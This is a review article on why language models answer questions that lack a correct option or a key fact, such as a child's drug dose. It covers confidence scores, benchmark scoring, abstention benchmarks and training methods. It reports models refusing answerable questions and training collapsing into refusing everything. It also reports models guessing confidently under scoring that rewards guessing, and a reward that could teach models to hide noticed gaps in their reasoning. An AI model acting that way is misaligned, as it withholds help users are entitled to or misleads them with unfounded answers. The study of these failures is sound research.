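Suppose the only doses listed are 200, 250 and 400 mg, all of them wrong, and Jev gives them probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%. Its confidence is then (0.80 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.70. The score measures how far the leading option is above an even split, so it is zero only if all the options are equally probable. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found that adding an option changes the odds between the existing ones, so Jev's probabilities are meaningful only for the list it was given.

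In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Jev's average confidence was 0.78 on lists of randomly chosen software tools with no correct choice. Yet it chose "none of the above" about 95% of the time once that option was available. It could evidently recognize that none of the tools fit, even though its confidence score didn't reflect this.

Removing the evidence instead of the right option has a similar effect. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) gave a decision model documents that contained only filler text. The model's average confidence was still 0.57. Two versions with further training averaged 0.67 and 0.83, close to their confidence on documents with real evidence. On a question with three possible answers, the original model gave the same answer for 91% of the filler documents, so it seems to have been giving a default answer.

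*Beyond Answer Confidence*, an October 2026 audit of Jev by Shankaranarayana, Runje and Jannink, also reports that confidence can stay high when the model has no information relevant to the answer. Demir cites the audit as a reason not to rely on a decision model's confidence to detect missing knowledge.

### Does behavior follow confidence?

Confidence is more useful for detecting a model's mistakes on sound questions. In *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026), Jev's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones on practical tasks with an AUROC of 0.94. When the researchers added an option to hand the question to a stronger model and told Jev to choose it when unsure, Jev chose it for only 3 of its 40 errors. All but one of the models tested were more accurate on the questions they kept when the same share was handed over based on low confidence instead of the model's own choice.

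Confidence was a poor guide to correctness when the input already contained the mistake. When a log included an out-of-date summary, the AUROC for the 11 models ranged from 0.18 to 0.66. For seven of them it was below 0.5, so they tended to be more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. A doctor who gives a model last month's weight for a growing child could get a confident but wrong dose for the same reason.

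Ordinary language models also often fail to act on their stated uncertainty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 100 on a very hard exam. The models expressed uncertainty but abstained about equally often whatever the penalty, much as GPT-5 mini did in Kim and Jung's mathematics test.

Ackerman (2025) reports more favorable results from testing whether models could use their confidence to make choices, rather than relying on what they said about themselves. Frontier models released since early 2024 showed increasing evidence of this ability, though it was limited. However, *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), which studied whether models answer from memory, search or abstain, found that part of what looked like self-knowledge was sensitivity to a question's wording.

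### What has been tested in medicine and law?

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Wagner trained probes on medical or legal exam questions, and their models were small compared with those hospitals and law firms can buy. The evidence on medical and legal questions comes from models' outputs instead.

In medicine, low confidence is a partial warning of errors. In tests by Du and colleagues, Jev's average confidence was about 0.78 on all answers and 0.70 on wrong ones, so it still gave many wrong answers with high confidence.

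Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho report that Jev gave a substantive answer to 52 of the 100 MetaMedQA questions about an invented organ. It chose "None of the above" on 38 of them and "I don't know" on the other 10. Under the answer key, only the 10 "I don't know" answers count as recognizing the problem. If "None of the above" also counts, Jev may have recognized it 48 times.

Handler and colleagues' cautionary prompt provides behavioral evidence from larger models. It made most of them abstain mainly when the right answer was missing. By contrast, the instruction to look for false assumptions made the small Llama model object to many sound questions too.

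Demir tested how well the probability that four decision models assigned to "none" separated legal questions that listed the right holding from those that didn't. The AUROC ranged from 0.73 for GPT-6 Luna Decisions to 0.89 for pplx-decider. Jev's was only 0.78, so its low wrong-pick rate came from caution rather than a better signal.

These legal results have the same possible flaw as the edited mathematics problems, because a replaced holding may leave a detectable pattern in the list. But ignorance of the case law probably doesn't explain all the wrong picks. When Demir showed the models only a case's citation and five holdings, the strongest models chose the right holding about three times in four.

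## Why do models answer anyway, and does more reasoning help?

Even a model that can detect a defective question may have learned that declining to answer isn't rewarded. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess on an exam because a blank answer scores zero.

### The scoring argument

Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing. A model with a probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average by answering, so answering is better than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. Even a blind guess among the four doses in the child's question earns a quarter of a point on average.

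Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so a version that guesses when unsure will beat an equally capable one that abstains.

The remedy, which some exams for people have long used, is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, answering beats abstaining when

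*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The examiner can thus choose how sure a model should be before it answers. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.)

| Chance of being right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, 3-point penalty |
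|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −2.00 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Kalai and colleagues also want the prompt to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can guess on a quiz but decline to answer where errors have serious consequences.

They tested this on four advanced models with 4,326 short factual questions in a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Before stating any penalty, they had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. By the paper's scores, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. The more careful version would lose on an ordinary leaderboard, but with a one-point penalty for errors, it would win by 0.28 points per question to 0.05.

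When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero without the double check, which is worse than if they had abstained every time.

### When no listed option can be right

The scoring argument doesn't easily explain why models answer answer-removed questions. Suppose the child's question lists only 200, 250 and 400 mg, and the model has worked out that the dose is 300 mg. None of the options can be right, so picking one earns no more than leaving a blank. If the list includes "none of the above", that option earns the full point, and a model that maximized its score would choose it. The proof by Kalai and colleagues doesn't cover lists without a right answer, because it assumes that some answer other than abstaining would earn the point.

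An uncertain model could still gain by guessing. If errors aren't penalized, even a 1% chance that 250 mg is right makes guessing worthwhile. But uncertainty is a poor explanation for Kim and Jung's results, because even when errors were penalized, the models they tested often picked wrong options on mathematics questions they could reliably solve.

Habit is a more likely link between scoring and these errors. Ordinary exam questions always list a right answer, so always picking the option that looks best never lowers a model's score. The model may keep doing this even when none of the options is correct.

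The argument fits missing-information questions better. If the question omits the child's weight, 300 mg could still be right, because the child may weigh 20 kg. When Machcha and colleagues deleted a key fact from each question, GPT-4.1 still chose the original answer on most of them. An exam that kept the original answer key would give credit for all those guesses.

Human ratings may add to the problem. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a reply. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns that preference. A rater comparing "300 mg" with "How much does the child weigh?" might find the first reply more helpful.

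### Twenty datasets of unanswerable questions

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on AbstentionBench, which combines 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They sort these into six kinds:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | an unsolved scientific problem |
| False premise | whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds |
| Stale | a question whose answer has changed since the model's training |
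| Subjective | a moral dilemma on which people disagree |
| Underspecified context | a medical question without the patient's details |
| Underspecified intent | a question that could mean two different things |

The researchers removed all patient information from the questions in MediQ, the medical dataset. Abstention recall on these questions was close to zero, the lowest in the benchmark. Models declined far more often in Afrasyab's similar test, but those models were newer and the prompt pointed out an option for declining.

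Another dataset was made from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by deleting everything before the question itself. Some of these shortened questions may still be answerable, the flaw that inflated Afrasyab's MedMCQA rates. Kirichenko and colleagues left out a set of web searches for this reason.

Size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

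Reasoning training made abstention worse. Abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, than in the ordinary models they were built from. It fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning models are strongest. When s1.1 could reason for longer, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results at different levels of reasoning effort.

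The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. An LLM judge, which was right on 88% of a hand-labeled sample, normally received only the final answer.

Two pairs of models are a narrow basis for a general claim about reasoning. Both reasoning models were also trained to imitate the written reasoning of stronger models, so the comparison doesn't show what reward-based training does.

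The Tülu 3 models provide some evidence on that, because their developers released a version after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved while the models learned from example conversations and then from comparisons of better and worse replies. It fell in the last stage, when training rewarded answers that a program had checked and found correct. This pattern is somewhat at odds with blaming preference ratings. But on questions with missing context, abstention dropped sharply in the first stage, perhaps because few of the example conversations lacked context.

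### Newer reasoning models

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in newer open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The test questions came from AbstentionBench and from school mathematics problems with one value removed. All seven reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing.

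The researchers also compared six reasoning models with their ordinary versions. Overall, the ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, mainly because of four of the six. The contrast may be partly because the reasoning models gave more right answers, not because they abstained less.

The reasoning models typically identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning. They then kept going, and wrote at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones. Liu and colleagues had found something similar in 2025. When they interrupted models partway through their reasoning, the models often correctly answered "I don't know".

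In a separate experiment, 83 people recognized unanswerable questions better than any of the reasoning models and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. But the people had an easier task. They saw examples of both kinds beforehand and had to start by marking each question as answerable or not. The models had a warning, but the format didn't require them to make that judgment.

### What happens when only right answers earn a reward

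One experiment comes close to a direct test of the scoring argument. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (May 2025) trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded attempts more likely. A right answer earned 1, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable math word problems before this training and 8% afterwards. The other three models refused 1% or fewer after training. The effect also appeared on SelfAware's factual questions with no definite answer, where the four trained models refused between 1% and 16%.

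The strict scoring counted a refusal only if the model wrote "I don't know" as its final answer, so a reply that the problem lacked information would have counted as a failure. The models refused fairly rarely even before the training, so the training worsened an existing weakness.

In two experiments, changing the reward had a large effect on how often small models guessed, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. When a tenth of the training problems were unanswerable and refusing those earned the point, the same Qwen model refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave partial credit for declining difficult mathematics problems that did have answers. Their most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by 3.1 percentage points.

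### Why reasoning helps in one medical test and not in another

When Bedi and colleagues removed the correct option from medical questions, the two reasoning models lost the least accuracy. But on MedAbstain, the benchmark with deleted facts, turning on reasoning made models abstain slightly less often. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two tests may require different skills.

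When 300 mg is removed from the list, a model can still solve the child's question by ruling out every option except "none". Choosing "none" completes the task in the usual way, so a habit of always answering does no harm here.

If the child's weight is missing instead, the model can reach a dose only by assuming a weight, and longer reasoning gives it more opportunity to do so. Training only on solvable problems never rewards a model for stopping to ask for missing information.

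On MetaMedQA, GPT-6 Sol was far better at choosing "None of the above" than "I don't know", which is some evidence that these are separate skills. However, the questions about an invented organ make that comparison less clear.

Reasoning can also help a model judge whether a case is complete, as it did when Watanabe and colleagues had models choose between two cases. That test scored models directly on how well they judged answerability.

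So checking options and judging answerability are different tasks, but reasoning seems able to help with both when the prompt asks for that judgment. It helps less when the model has to stop answering an ordinary question in order to object. DeepSeek-R1's results fit this explanation. It did much better when Bedi and colleagues listed a "none" option than when Handler and colleagues had it enter "null" in a form, though the studies also differed in other ways.

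The comparisons also measure different things. Bedi and colleagues compared models from different companies, which differ in much more than reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues compared models before and after reasoning training, while MedAbstain compared models with reasoning turned on and off. Reasoning training could make a model less likely to abstain even if writing out the steps helps it notice a problem with the question.

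Researchers could separate these effects by making two copies of the same medical questions, removing the right option from one copy and a fact needed to answer from the other. They would test one model on both copies, with reasoning on and off, and with and without a listed option to decline. If format matters most, reasoning should help on both copies when the option to decline is listed.

### Does searching help?

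A search can supply facts that a model never learned, but it doesn't help when a question has no answer. OpenAI argues in *Why language models hallucinate*, its summary of the 2025 paper, that some questions are unanswerable whatever a model's size, reasoning or search abilities. Kalai and colleagues add that when a search finds nothing useful, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without a Wikipedia search tool. Half of the 1,188 questions were unanswerable. The table shows how often some of the models answered the answerable questions correctly and abstained on the unanswerable ones.

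| Model | Right, no search | Right, search | Abstains, no search | Abstains, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.5% | 71.7% | 53.5% | 47.6% |
| o4-mini | 62.5% | 73.2% | 52.3% | 49.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 62.2% | 72.5% | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 62.2% | 72.8% | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Hermes3-3B | 35.0% | 54.2% | 60.8% | 27.5% |
| Reported average of all nine | 55.5% | 68.8% | 54.7% | 47.7% |

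Xie and colleagues describe the changes as a 24.0% gain in accuracy and a 12.8% loss in abstention, but these are relative figures. In percentage points, the gain is 13.3 and the loss is 7.0. More than half of the loss comes from Hermes3-3B, a small model. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average. (The reported average for abstention without search is also about a point higher than the individual results imply.)

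More reasoning had even less effect. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the cost per correct response but lowered the abstention rate only from 46.6% to 45.4%, a difference of about seven questions.

Models abstained least when a question was underspecified, with or without search. If a user asks for the capital of Georgia, for example, a search will find pages about Tbilisi and Atlanta, but none that shows whether the user meant the country or the US state. Similarly, a search might find the court decision missing from a lawyer's shortlist, but it can't find the child's weight unless someone has recorded it.

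How often the models abstained was closely related to what the search returned. When all the relevant documents indicated that a question had no answer, six models abstained 89% to 99% of the time. When all of them seemed to support an answer, the models abstained only 16% to 20% of the time. Documents indicating that a question had no answer made up 13% to 22% of the results, perhaps because people write less about what is unknown.

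This doesn't prove that the documents caused the abstentions, since questions for which the search finds such documents may also be easier to recognize as unanswerable. The researchers therefore added ten artificial documents about each question's unanswerability to the collection. Abstention rose by only 3.6 points, though the search may often have ranked those documents too low for the models to see them.

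GPT-4o-mini abstained less after a series of answerable questions in a conversation, but its abstention rate held steady after a series of unanswerable ones. Telling the six models in the prompt that abstaining was a valid response had a larger effect than the added documents. Their average abstention rate rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, and their accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points.

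## Can models be trained to decline without refusing good questions?

Refusing is easy to teach, as Shi and colleagues showed by adding unanswerable problems to a small model's training. It is harder to train a model to decline unanswerable questions and still answer the ones it can, and some studies don't check whether a model does both.

### Learning from examples of refusal

The older approach is supervised training, in which developers show the model questions with the replies they want and fine-tune it to give such replies. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, describe a version with three steps:

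1. Ask the model every question in a training set and compare its answers with the answer key.
2. Keep the correct answer as the target reply where the model was right. Where it was wrong, make the target a refusal, such as "It is not known."
3. Fine-tune the model on these questions and target replies.

After this training, LLaMA-13B declined 99.7% of SelfAware's questions with no definite answer, compared with 12% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it also declined many questions that did have answers. The table shows results for short factual questions, such as which country a politician is a citizen of. The last row is calculated from the share of questions the model answered and its accuracy on those.

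| LLaMA-13B | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 41.5% | 58.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.5% | 33.5% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with refusals | 38.3% | 5.7% | 56.0% |

The false-abstention rate was 56%. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the refusals removed about 28 points of wrong answers and 28 points of right ones, so about half of them withheld a right answer from the user. Refusals did less harm with the smaller LLaMA-7B, which declined 90% of MMLU questions but had done little better than guessing on them before the training.

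Zhang and colleagues prefer a milder version, which keeps the correct answer in every training example and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure". The model can then learn from the questions it got wrong, and users see both its answer and whether it is sure. LLaMA-13B trained this way still declined 97% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions.

### Labels that go out of date

A model trained with refusals was asked where Hippolyte Le Bas died, and it replied that this is impossible to know. He died in Paris, so the question was answerable even though the model didn't know the answer.

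Refusal labels based on a model's errors can therefore go out of date as the model learns, unlike labels based on answerability. If a question about a child's dose leaves out the child's weight, "I don't know" remains the right reply even after more training. But it becomes the wrong reply to the question about Le Bas once the model learns where he died. In the table above, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of right answers from 41.5% to 66.5%, so many labels based on the original model's errors were probably out of date by the end of training.

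Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) call this a dynamic conflict in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*. They briefly fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered confidently, then looked at the MMLU questions where it had originally given the right answer a probability below 50%. That probability rose on 69% of them. This figure includes even small rises, so many of these answers may still have been wrong. The probability rose on only about 13% of the questions that started above 50%, so the training may partly have made the model's probabilities less extreme.

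They also found a static conflict, in which two questions that look almost the same inside the model get opposite labels because the model happened to get one right and the other wrong. Their method, CRaFT, drops questions on which the model is already improving, then trains the model to refuse the ones it is least certain about. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, which declined the remaining questions. The researchers trained it on other MMLU questions for the MMLU columns and on a different trivia set for the Natural Questions columns.

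| Method | MMLU, right | MMLU, wrong | Natural Questions, right | Natural Questions, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8% | 33.1% | 40.3% | 59.7% |
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 50.0% | 17.0% | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| Refusal labels from errors | 63.9% | 21.6% | 17.2% | 25.6% |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 19.0% | 27.5% |

Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a way to reduce excessive refusal, but on MMLU the model trained with it declined 37% of the questions, compared with about 15% for the simpler method, and gave fewer right answers. CRaFT scores higher on their combined measure because, for this model, that measure deducts about two points for each wrong answer. CRaFT seems to have made the model more cautious without reducing its unnecessary refusals.

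On Natural Questions, CRaFT cut right and wrong answers by slightly more than half each, as declining at random would. Allowing "I don't know" in the prompt worked better. Llama 2 7B declined more selectively after the same training, losing 46% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones.

For a model with a search tool, labels also depend on what the search returns. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) trains such models to refuse when the model and its search results together lack the knowledge to answer. These labels could go out of date when the documents change, even if the model stays the same.

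Labels based on answerability avoid this problem, but they can be wrong from the start. Shi and colleagues used o3-mini to make competition problems unanswerable, checked some of the changes, and judged 87% of those to be correct. A bad change can leave an answerable problem labeled unanswerable, and training on it teaches the model to refuse a good question.

### Rewarding a refusal that names the missing fact

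Reinforcement learning doesn't need a model reply for every question, because software scores the replies that the model writes itself. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, used this method to train a model to decline and to explain what is missing. Besides one point for using the required format, a reply earns the following:

| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
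| The right answer | 1 | not possible |
| Any other answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", with a wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

For the dose question without a weight, "I don't know. How much does the child weigh?" would earn the full point, while "I don't know. How old is the nurse?" would earn 0.3. A small second model judges whether the explanation matches a reference, and it is stricter than o4-mini, a stronger model. In a sample of 174 explanations, it rejected 94 that o4-mini accepted and accepted only two that o4-mini rejected.

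Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, on about 4,600 worked examples that DeepSeek-V3 had written for questions from AbstentionBench. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on the mathematics problems from Shi and colleagues, about 30% of them unanswerable. They tested it on about 2,900 questions from the same sources.

| Model | Right, answerable | False-abstention rate | Answers an unanswerable question | Declines and explains correctly |
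|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8% | 18.8% | 90.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 40.8% | 44.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 31.9% | 55.1% |
| Same training, no unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 95.6% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, five examples in the prompt | 70.8% | 15.0% | 33.8% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 8.5% | 47.8% | 46.5% |

Compared with the original model, Abstain-R1 answered far fewer unanswerable questions, got more of the answerable ones right and refused only slightly more of them. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model improved on unanswerable questions without getting worse on answerable ones. But the same training without unanswerable questions produced a model that was right 67.5% of the time and almost never refused an answerable question. Compared with that model, learning to decline lowered accuracy by about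 10 points and raised false abstentions by 20 points.

Putting five examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, produced much of the same improvement without any training. With those examples, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was better than Abstain-R1 on three of the four measures and close on the fourth.

The worked examples mattered mainly for the explanations. When the researchers skipped them and used only reinforcement learning, the model declined 65% of the unanswerable questions but explained the problem correctly on only 8.5%.

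On the medical questions, Abstain-R1 declined 53% of the incomplete cases and correctly identified the missing information in 47%, while the original model declined none. One incomplete case describes a 67-year-old woman with worsening vision, but not how the loss began or what an examination found. Abstain-R1 responded that several diagnoses were still possible. Its false-abstention rate rose from 5% to 11%.

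Even so, Abstain-R1 was right on only 43% of the complete medical cases and answered 46% incorrectly. DeepSeek-V3 was right on 91% of them and wrongly declined 1%, but it declined only 21% of the incomplete cases. A clinic would probably prefer DeepSeek-V3 for complete cases, but neither model is reliable on incomplete ones.

### How training can end in refusing everything

Without the −1 penalty for refusing an answerable question, Abstain-R1's false-abstention rate rose from 20% to 36%, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 57% to 46%.

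When a model has no chance of solving a problem, answering earns no reward. Without the penalty for declining answerable problems, declining carries no risk and earns a reward if the problem is unanswerable, so the model does best by declining everything it can't solve. With the penalty, declining is better than answering only if the problem is more likely than not to be unanswerable, even if the model can explain the defect perfectly.

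Penalties for wrong answers can push a model further, until it declines everything. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and declining earns 0, so answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. In an invented training set, 40% of the questions are easy and the model gets 90% of them right, while the other 60% are hard and it gets 20% of them right. Answering an easy question scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average, and answering a hard one scores 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2.

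| What the model does | Average reward per question |
|---|---|
| Answers everything | −1.08 |
| Answers half of each kind | −0.54 |
| Answers 1% of each kind | −0.01 |
| Declines everything | 0 |
| Answers only the easy questions | 0.24 |

The best strategy is to answer only the easy questions. But training proceeds in small steps, and a model that answers everything can immediately raise its average reward by becoming less willing to answer any question, easy or hard. More steps in this direction keep raising the reward, so a developer tracking it would see steady progress as the model came close to declining every question.

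Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, proved that in a simplified model of training, a language model can collapse into declining every question. The collapse requires that answering everything loses points on average, that a limited signal shared by all questions controls the decision to answer, and that the model chooses whether to decline during training. As the model answers less often, it gets less feedback showing that answers to easy questions would earn points. Developers usually also penalize a model for drifting too far from its original behavior, but the penalty's corrective effect weakens by the same factor as the feedback.

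GRPO, a common training method, adds another problem because it compares several replies to the same question and rescales their scores. Suppose seven of eight replies decline and the eighth is wrong. After rescaling, the wrong answer is about 2.65 standard deviations below average, whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 1 point or 3. Once answers are this rare, every penalty works like a 1-point penalty, and the model learns to answer when it is more than 50% confident, instead of the intended 75%.

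The proof doesn't cover ordinary language models, but Che and colleagues also saw the collapse in practice. Within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. A larger model, tested in a single run, also collapsed but later began to recover.

One way to prevent this is to include more questions that the model can answer. In the invented example, once about 79% of the questions are easy, answering everything no longer loses points on average. Another way is to change the reward during training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for information. It first estimates how likely the model is to get each question right, then gives a smaller reward for declining the ones it can probably answer. The reward for declining falls, to as low as −1, if the model still refuses too much, and rises if it refuses too little.

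Che and colleagues propose leaving the decision to decline out of training. The model always answers and reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. Besides a reward for being right, it earns 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a wrong answer, this second reward is 0.36 if the model reports 80% confidence and 0.96 if it reports 20%. Whoever uses the model then sets the confidence below which it declines, and can change that threshold without retraining it. In their experiments, this method increased the share of questions answered and improved accuracy and calibration. But a doctor couldn't tell from a low confidence whether the model lacked knowledge or the case was incomplete.

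A separate program can also decide when to answer, without any training. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) use a language model to break a scientific question into conditions and a second model to check each condition against the evidence. They then withhold answers with low confidence, which reduced errors among the remaining answers. But the confidence score uses only the essential condition with the clearest evidence, so on biomedical questions, one well-supported condition can produce a confident "yes" even when the evidence for another is missing.

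Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and this can interfere with training them to decline questions they can't answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), models that learned to refuse unsafe requests first and unknown questions second became much worse at answering ordinary questions. Models trained in the opposite order largely kept their abilities.

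### Penalizing reasoning after the gap is found

Reasoning models often notice a missing fact early but keep going, which can lead them to assume a value, so Tsvilodub and colleagues tried penalizing the extra reasoning. A general penalty for length would also cut short useful work on difficult questions. Their reward, SURE, penalizes only the reasoning that follows the first mention of missing information:

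*r* = 0.5 + 0.5*a* − 0.5(*n* − *k*)/*n*

Here *a* is 1 if the model gives a right answer or correctly declines, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning has *n* sentences, and sentence *k* is the first to mention that something is missing. If no sentence does, there is no deduction. For the dose question without the child's weight, the reward works like this:

| Reasoning | Final reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
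| Mentions the missing weight in sentence 5, stops after sentence 6 | asks for the weight | 0.92 |
| Mentions it in sentence 5, stops after sentence 20 | asks for the weight | 0.63 |
| Mentions it in sentence 5, stops after sentence 20 | 300 mg | 0.13 |
| Never mentions it | 300 mg | 0.50 |

In the bottom two rows, a model whose reasoning doesn't mention the missing information gets a higher reward than one that mentions it and answers anyway. The reward could therefore, in principle, train a model to leave this out of its reasoning. In the experiments, however, the trained models still mentioned missing information at about the same point as before training, or earlier.

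Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on a mix of about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. The share of unanswerable questions that the models declined rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points, according to the results section (the abstract gives 14.7%). Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. A general length penalty reduced accuracy by 9 points.

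The efficiency penalty doesn't seem to explain the additional refusals. The researchers also tried a reward that gave credit only for the right outcome, with no penalty for long reasoning. The table compares the two rewards on AbstentionBench questions, leaving out those with subjective answers or false premises.

| Reward | Declines unanswerable questions | Right on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
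| None (original models) | 69% | 72% |
| Right outcome only | 85% | 69% |
| SURE | 77% | 72% |

Rewarding the models only for the right outcome led them to decline more often when they should, but barely shortened their reasoning. Training on unanswerable questions probably taught them to decline, while the efficiency term reduced computation and preserved their answers to other questions.

Tsvilodub and colleagues report a false-abstention rate, the share of answerable questions a model declines, for only one Qwen model, in a separate comparison. After SURE training, the model declined 83% of unanswerable questions and 18% of answerable ones. With a method from Liu and colleagues, which uses a probe to interrupt the reasoning, it declined 79% of unanswerable questions and 33% of answerable ones. The original model also declined 79% of unanswerable questions, but its false-abstention rate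 isn't reported, so it is unclear whether SURE made the model better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

### Does the training carry over to other questions?

Most of this training uses deliberately altered questions, so a model may learn to recognize the alterations. Shi and colleagues trained models on altered mathematics problems, then tested them on SelfAware's unanswerable questions, which people had originally posted online. A Qwen model refused 99% of these questions and a Llama model refused 70%. These results don't establish that the models recognized unanswerable questions, because all the answerable questions in the tests were mathematical. A model that had learned to refuse every factual question would have done just as well on SelfAware.

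Abstain-R1's results by subject include both error rates. In the table, each cell gives the rate before and after training.

| Questions | Declines unanswerable | Declines answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6% → 69% | 4.5% → 0.4% |
| Medicine | 0% → 53% | 5% → 11% |
| World knowledge | 21% → 59% | 22% → 39% |
| Ethics | 8% → 31% | 0% → 8% |
| Trivia about people and things | 36% → 61% | 9% → 12% |
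| South Indian classical music | 40% → 46% | 35% → 39% |
| MMLU | 15.0% → 14.6% | 4.6% → 2.6% |

The model improved most clearly in mathematics, the only subject in its reinforcement learning. The first stage of training also included medicine, world knowledge and ethics. In those subjects, the model declined more questions without a correct listed answer, but also more questions with one. The medical result doesn't show that training on mathematics carries over to medicine, because the first stage included cases from the same medical dataset.

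The last three rows are a better test because neither stage used those datasets. On trivia, warranted refusals rose by 25 points and false ones by only 3, which is encouraging. On music, both rates rose by similar amounts. On MMLU, which most resembles a medical or legal exam, the model became no better at declining unanswerable questions.

Demir's results with a fine-tuned Qwen model don't show whether models can be trained to decline legal questions that lack a correct option while still answering good ones, because the training and test questions were altered in the same way. There are also strong alternatives that need no training, such as the evidence checklist from Afane and colleagues and the cautionary prompt from Handler and colleagues.

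The HealthBench conversations that lacked context from the start would make a better test of transfer. Researchers could train a model on damaged exam questions, then measure how often it asks for the missing facts in these conversations and how often it asks needless questions in complete ones. They should also test the untrained model with a good prompt, because prompting might work just as well as training.

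## What do these failures mean for clinical and legal use?

Developers can't yet train a model to decline exactly the questions it should, so hospitals and law firms have to plan for both wrong answers and needless refusals. How well the test results apply to their software depends on whether it chooses answers from a list or writes its own.

### Which real tasks resemble the tests?

A program that sorts emergency patients by urgency has to choose one of a few levels, and billing software has to choose a diagnosis code, but a chatbot that answers a patient or drafts a brief doesn't choose from a list. When there is a list, whether the right option can be missing depends on the task.

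| Task | Can the right option be missing? | Can a deciding fact be missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning an urgency level | no, the levels cover every patient | yes, such as a blood pressure that nobody took |
| Picking a diagnosis code | yes, if the software shows only a shortlist | yes, such as a test result |
| Picking a drug the hospital stocks | yes, if the hospital doesn't stock the best one | yes, such as an allergy |
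| Picking a case from search results | yes, if the search missed it | yes, such as which state's law applies |
| Writing a reply or a brief | there is no list | yes |

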